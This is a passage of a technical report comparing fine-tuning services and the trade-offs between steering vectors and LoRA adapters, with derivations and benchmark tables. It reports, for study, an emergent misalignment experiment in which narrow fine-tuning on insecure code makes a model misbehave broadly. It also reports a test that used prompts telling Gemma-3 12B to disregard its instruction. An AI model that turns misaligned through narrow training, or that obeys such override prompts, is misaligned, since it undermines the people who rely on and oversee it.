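where ℓ₀ is the stored log-probability under the untrained model. In the example, the target response would get a weight of 0.27 and the opposite one 0.38, whereas DPO gives both 0.18. The split loss goes on pushing each response separately even when the gap between them is already wide. It may work well, but it is a different method and would need its own test.

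A user who wants to run DPO on Tinker with answers longer than one token still needs the client-side route. Tinker's interface imposes this limit, but not all managed training services share it, since Baseten computes the loss on its servers.

### Fireworks AI and Baseten

Fireworks AI's Training API has a serverless mode, in which customers share a pool of machines and train LoRA adapters, and a dedicated mode that can also train all of a model's weights. In Fireworks AI's *FiretitanServiceClient & TrainingClient*, the LoRA rank is the only setting that determines which parameters to train, and a rank of 0 selects full-parameter training. Neither mode has a documented option for training only one layer.

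Custom losses on Fireworks run on the user's machine, as in Tinker's client-side route, and Fireworks AI publishes a complete DPO example. Fireworks is also the only one of these services with a documented way to access hidden states, through the pooled state it provides for each text, as mentioned earlier. A user could use this to try an adapter version of Mack and Turner's unsupervised objective. They would store the pooled state e₀ from the model before training, then train the adapter to maximise ‖e − e₀‖², where e is the pooled state with the adapter applied.

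This has two problems. First, LoRA training normally starts with B at zero, so e equals e₀ and the gradient is zero, as it is for a steering vector that starts at zero. The user could avoid this by first maximising u · e for a random direction u. Second, the adapter's size has to be controlled. Mack and Turner rescaled their adapters after every step, but the Fireworks optimizer has no such operation, so the user would have to rely on weight decay or stop early.

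Baseten's service, Loops, also trains LoRA adapters. Baseten lists the model name, LoRA rank and maximum sequence length as a run's configuration, and doesn't mention a choice of layers or modules on its client page. A run can start from a checkpoint on Hugging Face, which would suit a researcher who wants to train on top of an existing fine-tuned model.

Loops has a built-in DPO loss, in beta. The user arranges the batch so that chosen and rejected responses alternate, and computes the untrained model's logprobs once, before the first optimizer step. The server then handles each pair in an ordinary training call. This is DPO rather than BiPO, because BiPO also requires running the model with the adapter subtracted, and Loops has no documented multiplier for doing that.

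The service's custom loss functions receive only logprobs, not hidden states. Its optimizer call returns the gradient's norm, which helps detect unstable training but does not reveal the gradient's direction.

Loops can also return the K most likely tokens at each position, and its cross-entropy loss accepts several weighted targets per position. A user can use these features to keep the adapter from changing the model more than necessary. They run the model on ordinary text before training the adapter, store the top 20 tokens at each position with their probabilities, and later use those probabilities as target weights. This approximates the whole-vocabulary penalty discussed earlier, but for 8,192 positions it requires storing 163,840 probabilities instead of about a billion.

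### Servers a user can run

Some Tinker-style servers run on the user's own hardware. A university group with GPUs could host one for its members, who would face the same remote-access questions as customers of a commercial service.

Together AI publishes one such server, xorl. According to Together AI's *Client SDK Overview*, it follows Tinker's network protocol and trains either all the weights or a LoRA adapter whose rank and scaling factor the user sets. It returns logprobs, and the examples use supervised and reinforcement-learning losses. Xorl's client has no custom-loss call. Tinker's client might be able to supply one, since the surrogate method needs only a forward call and a weighted cross-entropy loss, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

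AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* introduces TuFT, a multi-user server that works with Tinker's client software. TuFT has the same three switches as Tinker, for attention, MLP and unembedding, and returns each token's logprob. The guide's example uses two A100 GPUs to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so many laboratories could obtain the hardware for a small installation.

Twinkle, from the ModelScope community, has a wider set of losses. ModelScope's *Loss* lists DPO and mean squared error as well as cross-entropy and reinforcement learning, and has a page on building new ones. ModelScope's *Model Output* defines the standard result of a model run as the logits and the loss, without hidden states. A loss using this output could cover the whole vocabulary, which Tinker's custom losses can't conveniently do.

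### Adding steering vectors to an open-source server

An operator who controls the server can add what the commercial services leave out. Together AI's *API Reference* shows where the work would start in xorl. No endpoint on its list returns activations or adds a vector, but one source file defines all the endpoints and another defines the format of requests and responses. The operator would need to:

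1. add the layer, the position mask and the multiplier to the request format;
2. let a session create a vector of length d as its trained parameter, in place of A and B;
3. add multiplier × mask × v to the output of the chosen layer during the forward pass, with gradient tracking on from that point;
4. give the vector to the optimizer and leave every other parameter frozen;
5. save and load the vector together with Adam's averages; and
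6. apply the vector when the model generates text.

The third change takes a few lines of PyTorch on a single GPU. It is harder on a model split across machines, because the server has to place the vector on the right machine and adjust the mask if it has packed several texts into one sequence. Step 6 is easy to overlook. Xorl generates text through a separate inference server and copies the model's weights or a LoRA adapter to it. A steering vector is neither of these, so the inference server needs its own change before anyone can test the vector or train it with reinforcement learning.

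A steering vector that applies at every position can be trained as a bias. The output of layer L's MLP is added directly to the residual stream, so adding a constant bias b to that output has the same effect as adding a steering vector v = b after layer L. The operator could add one trainable bias to the MLP's last matrix and freeze everything else. Llama models have no bias there, so the inference server would have to accept the extra parameter. This method also provides no position mask, and BiPO would still need the multiplier.

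To support methods that compute their own updates, the operator would add the vector's gradient to the response. For Mack and Turner's objective, the server must also return activations from a second layer and accept starting vectors for the backward pass.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can't create fine-tuning jobs. Since 2 July, neither can organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to create new jobs.

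Existing fine-tuned models keep working only as long as their base models, which implies that customers don't hold the trained weights in a form they could run elsewhere. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each on 14 January 2027, so a customer who finishes training a GPT-4.1 model on 6 January will be able to use it for eight days. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended already. According to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, it was available only for o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

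Google, by contrast, is expanding its service. It offers supervised, preference and reinforcement training for Gemini models, and added reinforcement training to its web console in preview on 15 September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Preference training takes a prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred response, the same kind of data as BiPO. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends one or two epochs of supervised training on the preferred responses before preference training. Users can choose an adapter size of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, but the page describes no control over where the adapter goes.

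The user submits a whole job and can't request a single gradient step. The example in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* for reinforcement training sets the batch size, the number of responses per prompt and how often to save a checkpoint, and the service does the rest. Users can have their own web endpoint score the responses during training. The endpoint receives text and returns a score between −1 and 1. Google also lets users continue from an earlier checkpoint, so someone could run a series of short jobs and change the data between them, though each job would still use Google's loss and optimizer.

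Reinforcement training supports one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. When a job finishes, Google Cloud deploys the tuned model to an endpoint in the user's project and charges 1.5 times the base model's price to use it. The documentation doesn't describe a way to download the adapter.

Amazon Bedrock hosts models from several companies. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, along with several of Amazon's own Nova models and Llama models with up to 90 billion parameters. Users can apply reinforcement fine-tuning to Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes this workflow as fully automated. In February 2026, AWS made its fine-tuning calls compatible with OpenAI's, which could help customers who have to leave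 OpenAI's service.

According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, Bedrock gives the customer files of training metrics but puts the trained model in storage that AWS controls. The page makes no exception for open-weight models. This is a drawback for researchers who want to inspect an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B or run it on other hardware. Tinker or Loops would be a better choice for them if it offers the model.

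### Capabilities by service

None of these services documents a choice of layer. In the table, "unclear" means that the documentation cited above does not settle the point.

| Service | Trained parameters | Supervised, preference and reinforcement training | User controls single steps | Access to activations | Access to trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | LoRA, with three module switches | All three; preference loss usually client-side | Yes | None | Download |
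| Fireworks AI | LoRA or all weights | All three; preference loss client-side | Yes | One pooled state per text, layer unclear | Saved on the service; download unclear |
| Baseten Loops | LoRA; module choice unclear | All three; DPO built in (beta) | Yes | None | Download |
| xorl (self-hosted) | LoRA or all weights | Supervised and reinforcement; preference unclear | Yes | None | Files on the operator's server |
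| TuFT (self-hosted) | LoRA, with three module switches | Supervised; others unclear | Yes | None documented | Unclear |
| Twinkle (self-hosted) | Unclear | All three built in | Unclear | Standard output has logits only | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Supervised until 6 January 2027; preference unclear; reinforcement probably ended | No | None documented | Apparently none |
| Google Gemini | Adapter; size 1 to 16 for preference training | All three | No | None documented | Endpoint only; no download documented |
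| Amazon Bedrock | Unclear | Supervised and reinforcement, on different sets of models; preference unclear | No | None documented | AWS keeps them |

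## Whether a trained adapter can replace a steering vector

The managed services train LoRA adapters but not steering vectors, so a researcher who relies on these services has to decide whether an adapter can replace a steering vector. Both can change how a model behaves, but a steering vector makes one known change at one known layer, and some of its uses depend on that. The difference is easiest to see in the smallest possible adapter, which has rank 1 and acts on a single matrix.

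### A rank-1 adapter on one matrix

Put the adapter on W, the last matrix of layer L's MLP, and let x be the MLP's inner activations at some token. The matrix then outputs

Wx + (a · x) b

where a and b are the adapter's two trained vectors. In Llama and Qwen models this output goes straight into the residual stream, so the adapter adds (a · x)b where a steering vector would add v. It always pushes along the same line, but the strength a · x varies from token to token and can be negative. With a = (1, −1), a token with inner activations (3, 1) receives 2b, a token with (1, 1) receives nothing, and a token with (1, 2) receives −b.

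To find out how close an adapter comes to a constant vector, a researcher can record a · x over many tokens and compute its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The constant vector μb accounts for

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

of the adapter's average squared change. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5, that share is 94%, and the adapter is nearly a steering vector. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 2, the share is 6%, and the adapter mostly does something that no constant vector can do.

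The strength can be exactly constant on a small dataset. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 inner activations per token. If the training texts have at most 12,288 tokens, and no token's activations are a weighted sum of the others', then some vector a gives a · x = 1 on every token. The same a may still give a different strength on new text.

As described earlier, a trained bias at this matrix exactly matches a steering vector applied at all positions. *BitFit* (2022) fine-tunes models by training only their bias terms.

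Wu and colleagues argue in the RePS paper that a bias and a steering vector at the same layer follow different gradients. They write the new stream as h + f(Wh + c), where c is the bias and f is whatever the model does between the bias and the stream. They give the gradient for c as WᵀJᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of f and g is the gradient with respect to the new stream. The Wᵀ is a mistake because the model adds c after multiplying by W, so the correct gradient is Jᵀg. If f does nothing, as at the last MLP matrix in Llama and Qwen, the gradient is g, the same as for a vector at strength 1. The Gemma models they tested rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so J matters there and the two gradients differ.

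### The gradients of an adapter and a vector

For a steering vector the gradient is the sum of the gₜ. For an adapter BA on the same MLP's last matrix, with x in place of h, the gradients are

∂loss/∂B = Σ gₜ (Axₜ)ᵀ

∂loss/∂A = Σ (Bᵀgₜ) xₜᵀ

apart from a constant scaling factor. At rank 1 the gradient for b is Σ (a · xₜ) gₜ, a weighted sum of the same gₜ, and the weights can make a large difference.

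Suppose a · x is 1 at one position and −1 at another. If both positions have the gradient (1, 0), the steering vector's gradient is (2, 0), but b's is zero because the two terms cancel. If the gradients are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the steering vector's gradient is zero and b's is (2, 0). The adapter can therefore learn opposite changes for different tokens, which a fixed vector can't, but it may start with no gradient towards a change that every token needs.

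LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The gradient for A is then zero, so the first step changes only B, and the random values in A determine how much each position contributes to that change. Later steps change A as well. An adapter and a vector are therefore updated differently from the first step, even with the same data, layer and loss.

### Merging a ReFT edit into the weights

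A service that trains and stores only weights could still offer representation edits if users could convert those edits into weight changes. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They wrote the report with Claude Opus 5.5 and corrected 27 of its 41 numbered results after other models refereed it, but the argument about ReFT is short enough to check by hand.

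LoReFT's formula can be rewritten as

(I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

which is a matrix times h plus a constant. That looks like something a weight matrix and a bias could absorb, but there are two obstacles.

An adapter on a single weight matrix can't always reproduce a steering vector that is applied only at some positions. Suppose the same hidden state occurs at position 3, where the user applies the edit, and at position 7, where they don't. The matrix gives the same output in both places, but the edit requires two different outputs. Li and colleagues call this a local obstruction. They leave open whether changes elsewhere in the network could mark the positions and so reproduce the edit.

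Even an edit applied at every position generally can't be merged into the weights, because the residual stream bypasses each layer along a path with no weight matrix, and every later layer reads from that path. There are a few exceptions. A constant shift can go into the bias of the layer that writes to the stream, if it has one, and some models can absorb a rotation of the whole stream by rotating many of their matrices. Li and colleagues know of no way to merge LoReFT's edit in the middle of a network. The same obstacle applies to the DiReFT edits that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested at every token.

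An edit to the MLP's output, before it joins the stream, is much easier. If it replaces the output y with y + UDy at every position, then

(I + UD)Wx = Wx + U(DW)x

and this is a LoRA adapter with B = U and A = DW. Someone who can accept an edit of this kind can train it as LoRA on any service that allows a choice of layer and matrix. The edit no longer sees the rest of the stream, however, so it can't react to information that earlier layers put there.

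### Adapters at every layer

None of the managed services documents an option to choose which layers to adapt. If Tinker adapts every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen3-8B, a rank-1 adapter has 252 parts, seven in each of 36 layers, before counting the unembedding. Two of the seven matrices in each layer write directly into the residual stream, so the adapter has 72 writing directions, compared with one for a steering vector. The other five act indirectly. For example, adapting the query and key matrices changes which earlier tokens attention reads from.

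When every layer has an adapter, the change in the residual stream at layer 15 combines the effects of all the adapters up to that point, including how the frozen weights process their changes. A user can download the adapter, delete every part except the one at layer 15, and run the model again. But training adjusted all the parts together. If each of ten layers contributed a tenth of the effect, any one layer's part may do very little alone, so a small result wouldn't show that layer 15 is the wrong place to steer.

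At ranks above 1, even the individual columns of B have no fixed meaning. Li and colleagues use the fact that replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the product BA unchanged. A rank-2 adapter with columns b₁ and b₂ is therefore the same as one with columns b₁ and b₁ + b₂, if the rows of A are changed to match. Only the plane the columns span is a property of the adapter. At rank 1 the line through b is well defined, but flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the adapter unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from b alone which way the model moved.

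### Changing behaviour

Someone who only wants the model to write differently needs to know how well each method works. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors, adapters and written instructions on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Every method had the same 144 short texts per concept. Half of them contained the concept, and the fine-tuning methods used only that half. A judge gave each response three marks, which were combined as a harmonic mean, so a response that ignored the question or didn't mention the concept scored zero. For the vector methods, the study chose the best of 14 strengths using five instructions and scored it on five others, while the adapters had one fixed strength.

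Even so, the adapters scored higher than the steering vectors. Averaged over the four layers, LoReFT scored 0.741 and LoRA 0.615, compared with 0.239 for vectors made from averaged activations and 0.026 for vectors trained by gradient descent. A written instruction scored higher than all of these, at 0.894. Taken alone, these results would favour replacing vectors with adapters.

But those vectors were trained at a fixed strength of 1, which makes them very weak. The RePS paper, by a team with many of the same members, repeated the comparison, training all three kinds of edit at random strengths. The vectors were applied at one layer, and the rank-4 LoRA and LoReFT edits at four.

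| Edit | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Cross-entropy | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | Cross-entropy | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
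| LoReFT | Cross-entropy | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| *Written instruction* | – | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

On the 2B model, the adapters match or beat the vectors. On the 9B model, which method does better depends on the layer, and on the two largest models the vectors do much better. Wu and colleagues caution that a more thorough search for settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT, although they already ran 168 searches per method on the large models. The larger edits may also have overfitted, since there were only 72 training pairs. The table is good evidence that a vector can be enough for this task, but weaker evidence that LoRA is a poor choice on large models.

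The loss can matter more than the kind of edit. At layer 20 of the 9B model, changing the loss from BiPO to RePS raised the vector's score from 0.217 to 0.892, while the scores of the three edits trained with RePS ranged from 0.631 to 0.892. So even a user who has to accept an adapter should look for a service that supports the right loss.

Most of the concepts are topics or turns of phrase, taken from automatic labels that AxBench describes as skewed towards single words. The results may not carry over to character traits. They also don't cover adapters at every layer, which the managed services sell.

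Steering can also lower a model's accuracy on other tasks. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Qwen2.5-32B answered 74.0% of a small version of MMLU correctly without steering, 41.1% with cross-entropy vectors at all positions, 58.4% with vectors on four prompt tokens, and 63.8% with a written instruction. A managed LoRA adapter also acts on every token. It could do less damage than a constant vector, since a · x can be small where the concept doesn't belong. This is a guess, because the paper didn't test LoRA.

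The adapter's rank can also change what the model learns. Fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained LoRA adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on Qwen2.5-32B and found that this broad misbehaviour fell almost to zero as the rank rose. This could be partly because the higher-rank models answered more often in code, with the share of prose answers dropping from about 80% to 12%. But the misaligned share of coherent prose answers also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

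A low-rank adapter plausibly has to use a broad change already available in the model, such as a shift in persona, while a higher-rank one can learn the narrow task. If so, someone who wants a broad change of character, like those BiPO vectors produce, might get less of it from Tinker's default rank of 32 than from rank 1. The effect did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B, so it may be specific to the larger model. Training at two ranks and comparing the answers would be an easy check.

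An adapter is a reasonable replacement for changing behaviour. A written instruction is worth trying first, because it beat every trained edit in the table on the 9B, 12B and 27B models, but users can persuade the model to ignore it. Wu and colleagues told Gemma-3 12B to avoid certain kinds of output, then attacked with prompts that told it to disregard that instruction. Under this attack, the instruction scored at most 0.427 and a RePS vector scored 0.870. They didn't run this test with LoRA.

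### Claims about a direction in the frozen model

Interpretability researchers often want to show that a particular direction in the model represents a concept. A trained vector is limited evidence of this, because many nearly perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour. An adapter is even weaker evidence, because it has parts at every layer rather than a single direction to test, and because it changes the weights the researcher wants to explain.

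AxBench shows why the direction matters. If a vector w represents a concept, the dot product h · w should be higher on text that contains the concept. Wu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then used the same directions for steering.

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
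|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Rank-1 ReFT, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained at strength 1 | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| *Word counts, without the model's activations* | 0.914 | – |

The classifier's direction detects the concept almost perfectly but is nearly useless for steering. Showing that a direction carries a concept therefore requires testing both detection and steering, and the detection test can't be run on a LoRA adapter because it has no direction vector w.

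The detection scores are also weak evidence about how the model represents the concept. A classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.914 on this data, so vocabulary alone is enough to get a high score. A stricter test would use passages that express the concept without its usual words.

The rank-1 ReFT method in the table is interesting for a remote service because it trains one vector, w, for both detection and steering. During training, the model computes h · w for the hidden state h at every token and sets negative values to zero. It then averages the k largest values and adds w times that average to the residual stream at every token. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the remaining values. The server would have to run this function during training, since the amount added depends on the hidden states, but the user ends up with an ordinary vector.

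*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* finds that vectors trained for all positions have different best directions from vectors trained for a few prompt tokens. The best direction for a concept therefore depends partly on where the researcher applies it. Researchers can't observe this difference using a service that trains on every token.

A rank-1 adapter on a single known matrix would be a better substitute for a steering vector than a managed adapter. Everything else stays frozen, and the adapter adds one direction, b, scaled by a · x, to the matrix's output. The researcher can test b for detection and steering, but would also have to report how much a · x varies across tokens. If it varies a lot, the adapter may work mainly by using a to pick out particular tokens, rather than through the direction b.

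### Finding unknown behaviours

Mack and Turner's unsupervised method is informative about a model because the frozen layers between the vector and the target layer have to respond to the vector.

Adapters at every layer undermine this. An adapter just below the target layer can add a large change directly to the stream, which raises the objective without involving the model's own processing. Limiting the adapter's size wouldn't help, since training would still result in the most direct route. The Fireworks workaround described earlier, which trains an adapter to change a pooled hidden state, has this problem as well as those already mentioned.

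So a managed adapter doesn't replace a steering vector for discovery. Mack and Turner's adapters didn't allow such a shortcut because they acted only at the source layer.

### Changing the strength or sign at run time

A researcher can apply a steering vector at half strength, or subtract it, without more training. Kirk and colleagues' study of chatbot relationships relied on this. Users who have downloaded a LoRA adapter's weights can scale it in a similar way with one line of code. Replacing B with αB multiplies the adapter's output at each matrix by α.

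At a single matrix, this scales the change exactly. With adapters at many layers it doesn't, because each one reads activations that the lower ones have already changed. Take a hidden number h = 1 and two layers that each add α times the number they receive. The result is (1 + α)², so the total change is

+3 at α = 1

+8 at α = 2

−1 at α = −1

Doubling the strength multiplies the effect by 2.7, and reversing its sign produces an effect one third as large in the opposite direction. If the two layers added constants, the change would be 2α, which is proportional to the strength. The later layers of a real model also respond nonlinearly to constant vectors, so no method makes the effect exactly proportional to the strength, but stacked adapters add another nonlinearity.

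An intervention can be trained to work in both directions. BiPO trains with both signs, and Wu and colleagues trained LoRA and LoReFT with random positive and negative strengths as part of RePS. However, their suppression tests covered only vectors, so it is unclear whether adapters trained this way work at negative strengths. The managed services also don't document a way to apply such a multiplier during training. A user could train one adapter for the trait and another for its opposite by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, but this wouldn't guarantee predictable behavior at the strengths in between.

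### Recovering a vector from a trained adapter

It is tempting to train an adapter on a managed service and extract a steering vector from it afterwards. The method resembles averaging over contrasting texts, except that the contrast is between two versions of the model:

1. Run the original model and the adapted model on exactly the same tokens.
2. Record the residual stream at layer L in both, and subtract to get a difference D at each position.
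3. Average the differences to get v.
4. Add v to the original model at layer L and compare what it writes with what the adapted model writes.

A quick calculation after step 3 shows whether a constant vector has any chance. The share of the average squared change that v accounts for is

‖average of D‖² / average of ‖D‖²

which extends the formula for rank-1 adapters to any adapter. If the differences at two tokens are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0) and the share is 4/5. If they are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0) and the share is only 1/5.

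*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* supports this kind of check. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets, averaged vectors steered more reliably when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions. Those differences came from pairs of texts, so the finding may not hold for differences between pairs of models.

Measuring D at a higher layer captures more of the adapters' effects, but leaves fewer later layers for v to influence when the researcher adds it to the original model. At a high layer, D includes nearly all of the adapters' effects, so step 4 is still necessary even when the share is high. If the adapter works mainly by changing what attention reads, or by treating different tokens differently, v may have little effect even though the adapter works well.

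Recovery doesn't need gradients, but it does need the adapter's weights, access to activations, and either the original model's weights or a service that hosts them. That rules out Google's and Amazon's services, which don't release the tuned models. A user of Tinker or Loops would have to download the adapter and run the original and tuned models somewhere else.

On NDIF, a user could send A and B with the request and have NNsight add BAx at each matrix. For a rank-1 adapter on all parts of Qwen3-8B, the upload would be about 11 MiB. But NDIF also runs backward passes, so the user could train the vector there directly and choose its layer and positions. Someone who can run the model locally can often train the vector directly too, since training it needs only somewhat more memory than inference.

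The detour makes sense mainly for a researcher who can obtain activations but cannot run a backward pass, for example on a machine with barely enough memory for the model. Even if the recovered vector passes step 4, it describes what fine-tuning changed. To claim that the original model uses this direction, the researcher still has to test the direction on the original model's activations and see what happens when it is removed.
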